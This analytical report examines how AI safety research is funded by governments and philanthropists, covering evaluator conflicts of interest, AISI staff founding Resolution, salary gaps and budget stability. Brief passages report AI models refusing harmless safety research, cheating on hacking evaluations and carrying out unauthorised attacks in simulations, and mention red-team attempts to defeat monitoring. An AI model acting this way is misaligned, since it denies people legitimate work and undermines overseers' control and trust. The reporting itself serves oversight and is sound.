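METR has the strictest policy on money from AI companies. It refuses payment from them, and METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations from employees of frontier developers. The policy used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from some employees, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

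Even under the strict policy, METR depends on the companies for access. They give it large amounts of free computing time on their models for evaluations, and a company could withdraw this after an unwelcome report. Barnes acknowledged that free access was one of METR's conflicting incentives.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses payment that depends on the results and excludes staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. It also turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

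An industry-backed fund makes that last rule harder to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes Apollo, FAR.AI, FutureHouse and Faculty. The Forum's members include companies whose models Apollo evaluates. A pooled fund gives each company less influence than a direct grant would, but it doesn't eliminate the conflict.

Epoch works for both governments and AI companies. It prefers projects it can publish, though it sometimes makes exceptions for sensitive government work, and it asks for full editorial control over what it publishes. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors do not subsidise its clients.

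### Do paying customers weaken independence?

The main worry is that an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason not to embarrass the customer. Apollo bans payment for particular results, which addresses the crudest version, but no rule can stop an evaluator from hoping for repeat business. The risk is greatest when a company pays for a test of its own model. If AISI pays for a test of an OpenAI model, the evaluator has much less to gain from a flattering result, because AISI wants to know how dangerous the model is.

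Government money can create the same conflict when it pays for a review of the government itself. AISI paid SaferAI to review AISI's risk assessment methods, in a direct award recorded by DSIT (2025). SaferAI may have been completely frank, but it could have lost future work by criticizing AISI harshly. An independent donor would be a better funder for this kind of review.

Customers also influence which questions evaluators study. METR argues that independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to pursue the most promising research. An evaluator with many contracts could spend most of its time on tests that officials already know they want, and have little time left for risks that nobody has asked about. Other researchers also can't check or build on tests that stay private.

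One argument for government contracts is that relying on a single donor also threatens independence. Epoch gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving, and a change in that funder's priorities could force Epoch to shrink. FAR.AI argues that having several funders helps it keep its research independent and survive changes in funding. A government contract is especially useful for diversifying funding because the money comes from outside the small group of donors who support most of the field.

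So far, most of the contracts are too small to bring much of that benefit. A nonprofit that gets 5% of its income from a government and 90% from one foundation still depends on the foundation. The price also matters. If a contract pays more than the work costs, the nonprofit can spend the surplus on research that no customer has ordered, as Epoch does. If it pays less, donors cover the difference and so subsidise the government's testing.

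## What each kind of money pays for

Governments pay for most of the testing that depends on early access to models or on secret knowledge, and for most defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Philanthropists pay for nearly all the advocacy, public communication and training of safety researchers. They probably also pay for most independent interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Government and philanthropic funding overlap mainly in evaluations and alignment research.

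| Kind of work | Who pays | Public example | Philanthropic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mostly public | £120m more for AISI, also for research and standards (October 2026) | About $25m for benchmarks for AI agents (2024) |
| Chemical and biological risk | Both | £100m for the AI Biosecurity Lab (October 2026) | Over $150m in Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants (2026, to September) |
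| Cyber risk | Mostly public | £70m for a centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure (October 2026) | Part of the OpenAI Foundation's $130m for AI resilience (June 2026) |
| Alignment theory | Both, with more from donors | At most about half of the £27m Alignment Project (February 2026) | $160m for Resolution (July 2026) |
| Interpretability | Probably mostly philanthropic | Part of the US National Science Foundation's $20m programme (2023) | $143,000 for Timaeus (August 2023) |
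| Security of AI systems | Both | £8.2m for the Laboratory for AI Security Research (November 2024) | At least $5m for inspections between AI companies (2026) |
| Policy research and advocacy | Mostly philanthropic, especially advocacy | £720,000 for the International AI Safety Report (May 2025) | $300,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (2025) |
| Public communication | Philanthropic | – | Sum unclear (Coefficient Giving's open call in 2026 covers media) |
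| Training of researchers | Mostly philanthropic | £4m for doctoral students at two general AI laboratories (June 2026) | $250,000 for the project that became MATS (2019) |

The table is based on what each funder said its money was for. "Both" means that government and philanthropy each have a substantial programme, while "mostly" is a judgement based on the size and number of programmes. Neither AISI nor Coefficient Giving divides its spending into categories like these.

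### Where the sorting is weak

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) £120 million could belong in several rows, because AISI does more than test models before release. It also runs large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, and it has compared the hacking skills of open models with those of closed models already on the market.

Philanthropic grants are hard to divide too. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants using the websites of 89 recommended organisations, and put 86% of the money under AI. That works for broad causes, but a particular grant may have paid for something different from the work an organisation describes on its website. FAR.AI's $30 million would fall into at least two categories, since *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans for both technical research and a new governance division.

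Coefficient Giving's public database is also missing some of the largest grants. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it does not include the grant to Resolution or the latest one to Redwood Research. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, so the share for cyber risk is unknown.

The evidence is weakest for public communication and interpretability. Public communication has no usable sum. For interpretability, the philanthropic example is small and the public one is an unknown share of a wider programme. The categories of cyber risk and the security of AI systems also overlap. Sims reported in Security Matters that the Laboratory for AI Security Research would improve Britain's cyber resilience, so its £8.2 million could go in either row.

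### Why governments pay for testing

Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires people who understand the weapon, and some of what they know is secret. AISI has recruited from the intelligence agencies as well as from universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times. A foundation could pay a retired weapons scientist to advise a nonprofit but could not give the nonprofit's staff security clearance.

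Governments also have agreements with AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which it kept from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

But AISI has no legal right to this access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the White House asked companies in September to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence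 of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A government can ask its legislature to turn such an agreement into a legal duty, which no donor can do. The European Union has already put some testing duties into law, while Britain's approach is voluntary (ITPro, *Reports*). *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in the British parliament in September called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for AISI.

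Governments have to justify their spending to voters, so they tend to fund work that addresses familiar threats or promises economic benefits. When the UK government opened AISI's Challenge Fund, it said that tackling AI risks would raise public trust, encourage adoption and so help growth. HM Treasury likewise argued that the security measures in the October 2026 Budget would give investors the confidence to build in Britain. About 71% of the £415 million it announced for those measures was for cyber defence and biosecurity. A minister can explain a centre that protects power stations far more easily than a theorem about systems that do not exist yet. But Britain has paid for alignment theory as well.

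Governments are even less able to fund campaigns. UnHerd (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI has also urged ministers to use AISI as the basis for an independent regulator. Whoever funds ControlAI, a ministry could hardly pay it to lobby that ministry. Governments do pay for policy evidence, such as the International AI Safety Report, but they choose the subject and can stop paying if the findings become inconvenient.

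### What donors can do that governments find hard

Donors can back an idea that will probably fail. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March 2026 that the organization should not lose its willingness to bet on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics".

Coefficient Giving was then preparing to grow even faster in 2027 and 2028, which may make the habit harder to keep.

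Small grants suit such bets. In August 2023 four people who chose grants through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside models during training. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million grant. Manifund picked this success to help raise more money, so it is weak evidence of how often such bets succeed. It does show that donors can fund a group that barely exists. A public programme that requires an established host organisation and agreed milestones would have struggled to do so.

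Donors can also make grants quickly, without a committee. According to Manifund, about 40 people can each approve roughly $400,000 to $500,000 in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund between its normal rounds. Together they have about $20 million, roughly three times the size of AISI's Challenge Fund.

Some donors pay for work that governments or companies may dislike. Jaan Tallinn, for example, wants liability laws for AI and committees that could veto its development. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, supports international cooperation in Asia, including with China. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and parties active in AI policy. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 towards meetings of leading scientists on AI risks, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence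 Forum Institute*.

Donors worry about public reactions too. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Its chief executive admitted that the 2026 round had caused confusion, and that some applications the fund's evaluators recommended did not go forward. A critic of government may find a donor more easily than a public grant, but must still satisfy the donor.

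Donors cannot compel AI companies to grant access. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies would check each other for security risks, such as leaks and escapes from test environments. A government could order such inspections by law, but donors can only make them more attractive, and even $20 million is a small incentive for companies with revenues in the tens of billions.

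### Berger's case for acting before governments

In a September 2026 interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger defended philanthropy's role in AI safety. He thinks philanthropy should pay for causes that have a strong ethical case but no paying customers and no majority of voters behind them. AI safety looked like one of these causes ten years ago, when most people found the subject strange.

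The second step of his argument is that governments move too slowly to build safeguards for a technology that changes this fast, and companies should not regulate themselves. Philanthropists can therefore pay for technical expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", and regulators can later hire the people donors have supported. Berger adds that government institutes have had difficulty keeping staff.

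Berger's best example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million in November 2025. Berger says organisations like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because public grants came too late and were too small to build a laboratory of that size.

When the EU AI Office needed tests for chemical and biological risks, it contracted a group led by FAR.AI instead of hiring its own experts. It could do this because donors had already helped fund FAR.AI's growth.

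Berger's point about staff is weaker. He gives no figures, and donors may contribute to the problem by paying for jobs that compete with those at the institutes. AISI's alignment team has already left. His timing argument also fits regulation better than testing. AISI had been testing models for almost three years when he spoke, so donors no longer need to keep that work going until a government is ready.

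### The case for testing as a public duty

Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that checking AI companies' work "is the job of democratic institutions". Olson (2026) argues in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that AI most lacks government oversight and that Britain is best placed to provide it. Both were discussing companies that test themselves, not donors, but the principle also applies to donors because foundations aren't democratic institutions either.

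Applied to philanthropy, the argument is that tests help decide which risks the public has to live with, and voters cannot remove Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn for getting this wrong, as they could a minister. Donors also affect oversight long before anyone makes a formal decision, by choosing which dangers researchers study and who gets training. Berger hopes regulators will hire people from donor-funded groups, but on this view that would be part of the problem, since those people may bring the donors' assumptions with them.

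The objection is stronger for future donations, because people who owe their wealth to AI companies could end up paying for much of the scrutiny of those companies. According to Smith, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger calculates that this would mean around $40 billion a year if donors spent a tenth of it annually, though only some of that would go to AI safety.

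Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation". According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving said in October that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep its AI policy grants free of a financial interest. The rule covers new investments, but not the interests of outside donors who own shares in AI companies. Astralis is stricter and refuses money from company employees, though few large funders could afford to do the same.

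Public control has its own conflicts. The British government tests AI models but also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and the White House could interrupt AISI's access to models without British voters having any say. Donor-funded researchers are useful partly because they can criticise official tests and examine risks that ministers would prefer to ignore.

The objection is therefore convincing about decisions but much less so about research. A private donor should not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, or choose the officials who do. But a donor who pays for a better test takes no decision away from anyone, as long as the researchers publish their methods and officials can reject them. Berger seems to accept much of this, since he describes philanthropy as preparing for regulators rather than replacing them.

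### Where one source could replace the other

In most rows of the table, neither governments nor donors could easily replace what the other provides. No ministry would take over campaigns against its own policies if donors stopped paying for advocacy, and grants could not buy a substitute for AISI's access to secret information. Evaluations and alignment research are the main exceptions.

Public and philanthropic money can replace each other in building evaluation tests and tools, because a benchmark for AI agents works equally well whoever paid for it. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so donors have less reason to fund a rival. Joint funding is also common. The AI Safety Fund, which supports independent evaluations among other work, raised over $10 million from four AI companies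 and from philanthropists including Tallinn and the Packard Foundation, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Governments also pay the same evaluators through contracts.

The tests themselves are harder to replace. A nonprofit can take over an ordinary test of a model's hacking skills if the company gives it access, but it cannot take over a classified weapons test. AISI cannot fully replace an outside evaluator either, because someone has to be free to criticize the government's own tests.

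In alignment research, either government or philanthropic money can pay for a mathematician to work on the same problem. The Resolution grant of $160 million (about £119 million) is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, which is only partly publicly funded. Donors could replace Britain's share of that project fairly easily, but AISI would have to spend its entire planned budget for two years to replace the Resolution grant.

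Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them. They want it to help British companies that check AI systems, and to plan research with ARIA on subjects such as verification. If ministers took this advice, ARIA could still fund some of the same work as philanthropists, but alignment researchers would be less able to turn to AISI instead of donors.

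The AI Biosecurity Lab could create another overlap between public and philanthropic funding, although the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) presents philanthropic money as additional to public funding, not a replacement for it. Training could eventually become another area of overlap. Britain already pays for doctoral students in AI, as DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* describes, and universities could direct some of those places towards safety. For now, students who want to specialise in AI safety depend mainly on programmes such as MATS.

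## Staff who move between government institutes and philanthropy-funded organisations

Governments hire people who trained in donor-funded programmes, and some government researchers later leave for donor-funded organisations. The largest such move came in 2026, when AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team left to found Resolution, a nonprofit that soon won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Irving gave family reasons for leaving, but the pay gap between the two organisations is large. The lowest salary Resolution advertised for a research scientist that September was about a fifth above AISI's usual maximum.

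### From donor-funded programmes into AISI

Alex Holness-Tofts built a headhunting tool for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity rooted in effective altruism. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, the tool has led to more than 50 placements in AI safety and governance. He also co-founded LASR, which trains AI safety researchers, and helped write the effective altruism movement's first introductory course. AISI gained an experienced organiser whose earlier work others had funded. He led strategy and operations there for the Alignment Project, a large public grant programme, and brought that experience to Resolution when he became a co-founder in 2026.

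We can rarely calculate how much donor money helped prepare someone for a government job. Training grants give some idea of the scale, such as the £845,790 that Longterm Wiki lists for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) in January 2025. ARENA's graduates can work for any employer, so the grant subsidises AI companies that hire them as well as AISI.

### Fellows in Washington

Fellowships create a closer link, because a donor can pay people while they work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, trains people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It then helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Open Philanthropy was Horizon's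 first funder.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon has continued since then, and the notice for its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* mentioned a community of more than 85 other fellows and alumni, some of whom specialise in fields other than AI. It is unclear whether any of them have worked at CAISI.

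Bordelon's main objections were that the fellows belonged to a network that wanted catastrophic risks at the top of the agenda, possibly at the expense of other concerns, and that AI companies with ties to the network might benefit. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the influence as covert. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objected that fellows had sometimes worked on policies that affected effective altruists' goals. It added that many in the movement support restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

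Donors and their advisers defend such programmes by pointing to their results. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, reported that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Berger offers a more general defence, arguing that regulators can later hire people whom donors have supported.

Neither defence addresses who sets the fellows' priorities. A perfect retention rate makes the programme good value for a donor, but a critic could cite the same figure as proof of lasting influence. The charge of secrecy is weaker, because Horizon advertises its fellowships and publishes a list of its fellows. But the conflict of interest was real, because in 2023 Dustin Moskovitz was helping to pay people who advised legislators on AI while he still held his stake in the AI company Anthropic. This was less of a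 problem with Holness-Tofts's move to AISI, because AISI chose him for the job and directed his work.

### How Resolution began

Like Irving, Tom Reed left AISI for an organisation with ties to effective altruism. Reed, who mostly worked on testing models before release, went to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. But Irving was much more senior, and several colleagues went with him.

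He had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind before joining AISI as a research director in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, his farewell post, he called the institute his "favourite job to date" and wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He had mixed feelings about leaving and planned to remain an adviser. He did not give bureaucracy as a reason for leaving, and thought the friction of working in government had in many ways lessened.

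Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Three of its founders, Irving, Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, the research group that began with small grants from individual donors. More researchers from both organisations joined them.

Resolution's founders believe that superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years, and that AI companies mostly fix problems after they appear. Resolution wants stronger reasons to expect, before anyone trains such a system, that it will behave safely. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to automate much of the research.

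The founders wanted one large organisation partly because their research is complementary. Timaeus studies how a model's behaviour develops during training, which could show when to intervene. The AISI team worked on scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help supervise more capable ones, which could show what behaviour to encourage at that point. They also expected a large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones, and to spread the cost of good security over more research.

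Irving and his colleagues considered joining an AI company but decided against it because they wanted to be free to say so loudly if their research found only obstacles, and because they thought safety teams inside companies had settled on too few approaches. These reasons don't explain why the work could not have continued at AISI, which is also independent of the companies. Irving moved for family reasons, but his colleagues may have had other reasons.

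### The $160 million grant

Resolution set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and Coefficient Giving granted it up to $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million of that is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving is the only funder at first, though Resolution hopes to attract others once it has results.

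The two sides went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Pirate Wires (2026) dated the announcement to the second week of July, so the talks began before Resolution launched in June. The founders may have wanted some prospect of funding before committing, as most people starting an organisation would. That is not evidence that money caused the move, and none of the reasons they gave concerned their own pay.

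The full grant equals two years of AISI's planned budget, and the base alone equals about 16 months. But the grant will last several years, and Resolution has not announced how many. If it lasts four, Resolution will have $27 million a year from the base, about a third of AISI's annual budget, or $40 million with all the conditional money, which is half. Resolution will probably still spend more on alignment research than AISI does, because AISI's budget must also cover tests for cyberattacks, weapons and other risks.

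Resolution may earn the conditional money quickly. At its launch, it aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A later operations job advert on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* described it as growing to more than 60 people in six months.

### AISI's alignment work after the departures

AISI lost much of its capacity to fund and guide outside alignment research, and the Alignment Project's planned second round did not open. In August AISI still offered grantees help from its "Alignment team" on its website. Some members may have stayed, or the website may have been out of date.

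Testing for misalignment continued because a separate group, AISI's Alignment Red Team, does it. The team looks for signs that a model might deceive its users, seek power or sabotage research. In one example from a March job advertisement, AI Security Institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the team tested Claude models before release and found that they sometimes refused to help with harmless safety research. Anthropic then ran its own tests for the problem and fixed it in the next model.

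The wider Red Team kept publishing after Irving's group left. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and described its attempts to defeat the systems AI companies use to monitor their models. In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The departures therefore hurt the institute's grantmaking and theoretical research far more than its testing.

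That August, AISI also appointed Henry de Zoete, who had helped to set up the institute, as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Neither replaced Irving as chief scientist. Irving had invited experienced researchers to apply for his job in his farewell post, but it is unclear whether AISI has found a successor.

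### The difference in pay

The AI Security Institute's September 2026 advertisement *Misuse Red Team* offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. In the same month, Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* listed five salaries, from $236,000 to $930,000, for philosophers and other researchers. Strong candidates would usually start at $236,000 or $346,000.

Two other job advertisements put these salaries in context, one for a *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety nonprofit, and one for an alignment researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco.

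| Employer | Job | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Research scientist or engineer | $87,000 to $194,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Manager in AI governance | $120,000 to $230,000 |
| Resolution | Operations | $198,000 |
| Resolution | Research scientist | $236,000 to $930,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $295,000 to $500,000, plus shares |

The AISI figures use $1.34 to the pound. Even Resolution's operations job pays slightly more than AISI's top researchers usually get.

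Including pension contributions narrows the gap between AISI's top level and Resolution's lowest-paid research scientists from 21% to 10%. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, but only £74,605 of the £145,000 paid at its top level counts as base salary, and the rest is a technical allowance. Its contribution is about £21,600, which brings the total to about $223,000. Resolution contributes 4%, which brings the total for its scientists to about $245,000.

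AISI's highest total salary stayed the same between its March and September 2026 advertisements. The base salary at that level rose by £5,835 and the technical allowance fell by the same amount. Senior researchers did get a larger pension contribution.

Resolution's pay is not typical of donor-funded employers. It describes its pay as well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's pay range overlaps heavily with AISI's. Living in Berkeley is also expensive, and American technology salaries are generally higher than British ones. Resolution mainly competes with AI companies and can't match the shares they offer. When Irving spoke to 80,000 Hours about recruiting top theorists, he told Reed that "we can pay them well".

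### Who bears the costs

Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and does not currently intend to train people who need a lot of mentoring. It has acknowledged that this could worsen the shortage of experienced staff and leave fewer openings for younger researchers. Others must therefore pay for its recruits' early careers. AISI hires some junior staff and gives them time and money for training, and Irving recommends it as a place to start a career. Donors also fund early training through programmes such as MATS and ARENA. A public institute that trains a researcher for three years can lose most of the benefit if a better-paying nonprofit then hires them. Donor-funded programmes likewise bear the cost of training graduates who go to AISI.

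Security is another cost that governments and philanthropic funders may both pay. Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outside groups that lack strong security. AISI's staff already get early access to several such models. Some of Coefficient Giving's money will probably pay for protections similar to those Irving's team had in government.

AISI could afford to match Resolution's pay for a few people. Raising a researcher from £145,000 to Resolution's second pay level, about £258,000, would cost £113,000 a year before pensions and taxes. Doing this for 20 researchers would cost £2.3 million, or about 4% of AISI's planned budget. For 100 researchers it would cost £11.3 million, or 19%, and AISI would have to cut other work or find more money. Ministers might also struggle to justify such salaries to other civil servants.

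AISI can also compete by offering early access to models and contact with senior officials, and Irving thinks its research affects policy unusually directly. Resolution plans to publish openly by default unless a result could be misused. AISI will therefore still be able to use much of what its former staff discover there, but it will no longer be able to assign them to questions that ministers need answered.

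## How stable each source of money is

Since 2023, public AI safety budgets have changed less from year to year than philanthropic giving. Governments have been quicker to change what the money is for, especially in the United States, where CAISI has had two new names and a new mission while its budget has stayed at roughly $10 million a year. Philanthropy is safer for a group that already has a signed multi-year grant. But the collapse of one donor in 2022 left many grantees unpaid, and much of the money people in the field now expect depends on the value of AI companies' shares.

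| Source | How far ahead it promises money | Who can cancel it | Recent change in the sum | Change of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | To March 2030 | Ministers | Planned cut from £69m to £60m a year, then £120m extra | Narrower remit since February 2025 |
| CAISI | One fiscal year | Congress or the administration | Apparently little, at about $10m a year | New mission in 2025, closer White House control in 2026 |
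| Coefficient Giving | Two or three years in some recent large grants | Tuna and Moskovitz, for new grants | From $351m in 2025 to over $1bn in 2026 | Withdrawal from some subjects in 2024 |
| Anthropic's co-founders and staff | No published dates | Each donor | Too early to say | Mostly undecided |
| OpenAI Foundation | About a year | Its board | From about $41m in 2025 to $1bn approved in 2026, for all causes | From community grants to health, jobs and AI resilience |

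### Britain after the 2024 election

A Conservative government created AISI eight months before Labour won the July 2024 general election. The new government kept the institute and gave it £66 million for 2025/26. AISI has since outlasted a chancellor and the department it belonged to, so it doesn't seem to depend on any one minister.

In August 2024, after the election, Labour dropped £1.3 billion of other AI spending that the Conservatives had announced: £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the Conservatives had never set the money aside. The government revived the Edinburgh supercomputer in June 2025 with £750 million.

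When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's 2023 founding paper had listed biased outputs among the first subjects for testing. Researchers who studied bias therefore lost a possible funder, although the institute's budget did not shrink. The change was probably good for researchers who worry about catastrophic risks, since it put weapons and cyberattacks first.

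AISI has the longest published plan of any source in the table. But ministers can change that plan without a vote in Parliament. They have already changed it once, after 16 months, though in AISI's favour. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, so a newly elected government will be in charge for at least the last few months of the plan.

An institute's budget can stay steady while what it funds changes greatly. In 2026, AISI kept its £60 million budget but dropped the second round of the Alignment Project, so outside researchers had nothing to apply for.

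### The attempt to cut NIST

CAISI gets its money from NIST, whose budget the Trump administration tried to cut for fiscal 2026. MeriTalk put the proposed cut at $325 million from the 2025 level. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* shows a decrease of about $628 million from the 2024 level.

Both figures are right. The administration wanted to cut $325 million from NIST's own programmes, $175 million of it from a scheme that helps manufacturers and $150 million from research. The other $303 million had paid for projects that individual members of Congress requested in 2024. That money had evidently gone by 2025, so it counts as a cut only when measured against 2024.

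Only the $150 million would have come out of the account that pays for CAISI. That cut would have removed 579 posts, some of them vacant. NIST said that its laboratory cuts would let it invest in priorities such as AI, so CAISI's budget might have stayed the same or even grown.

Congress rejected the administration's request. A House subcommittee raised NIST's total to $1.28 billion, and the final agreement came to $1.85 billion, according to Strategic Partnerships, a government contracting consultancy. Much of that money was for buildings and members' projects, so the total overstates Congress's support for NIST. NIST's own research programmes received $844 million, slightly less than the $857 million they received in 2024 but about a fifth more than the administration had requested.

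A year later the same administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. Presidential requests have therefore varied much more than CAISI's actual funding, so a proposed cut or increase is weak evidence of what the centre will have to spend.

### CAISI's changes of mission

Congress can protect CAISI's budget more easily than its purpose. No law had established the institute, so Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, needed no vote to turn it into CAISI in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the change. The department complained of censorship and regulation justified by national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The centre kept testing for cyber and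 biological risks, but it also had to assess foreign systems and guard against foreign regulation.

The centre has lost staff throughout. Its first director left in February 2025, and NIST dismissed dozens of recently hired staff soon afterwards, though it is unclear how many worked on AI. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A centre of perhaps 30 people can't easily absorb such losses, even if it has the money for every post.

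An executive order in June 2026 then gave some of the most important testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that NIST was only one of the bodies they had to consult. Hindustan Times cited people familiar with the matter who said some administration officials thought this duplicated CAISI's existing work.

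Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. Fall was still in charge then, so the later lack of a director cannot have caused the halt. The centre has kept publishing some other work. NIST lists its guidance on preparing for incidents during "super intelligence" training. The guidance almost certainly dates from after 29 September, when President Trump told agencies to use that term instead of AI, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

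According to the news site The Information, cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the science director, Michael Kratsios. By early November, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). The White House replaced Cairncross in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, so the staff may already have a different supervisor.

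Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, in which case the centre would have a larger budget but its testing would be less independent.

The centre's role could change again early in 2027. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The deadline is around the start of February, counting from the force's announcement on 4 October.

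### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund, backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022, and its staff hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By the autumn it had committed about $160 million, some of it to AI safety. On 10 November the staff resigned and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

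Grantees who were still waiting for payment lost the money, and Transformer describes nonprofits that had made plans around grants they never received. Grants already paid were also at risk, because the people winding up an insolvent company can sometimes demand its donations back for creditors. Effective Ventures, a group of effective altruist charities, agreed to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought FTX's customers had a better claim to it.

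After FTX collapsed, other donors helped but also became more cautious. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees but paused most of its other new commitments on long-term risks until it could judge how much money the field had left. The collapse could therefore also hurt groups that had never applied to FTX.

FTX was unusual because Bankman-Fried had taken customers' money. When an honest donor loses wealth, future grants shrink, but nobody gains a claim on grants already made. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that, for this reason, donations from Anthropic's staff would be safe from such claims even if the whole industry collapsed.

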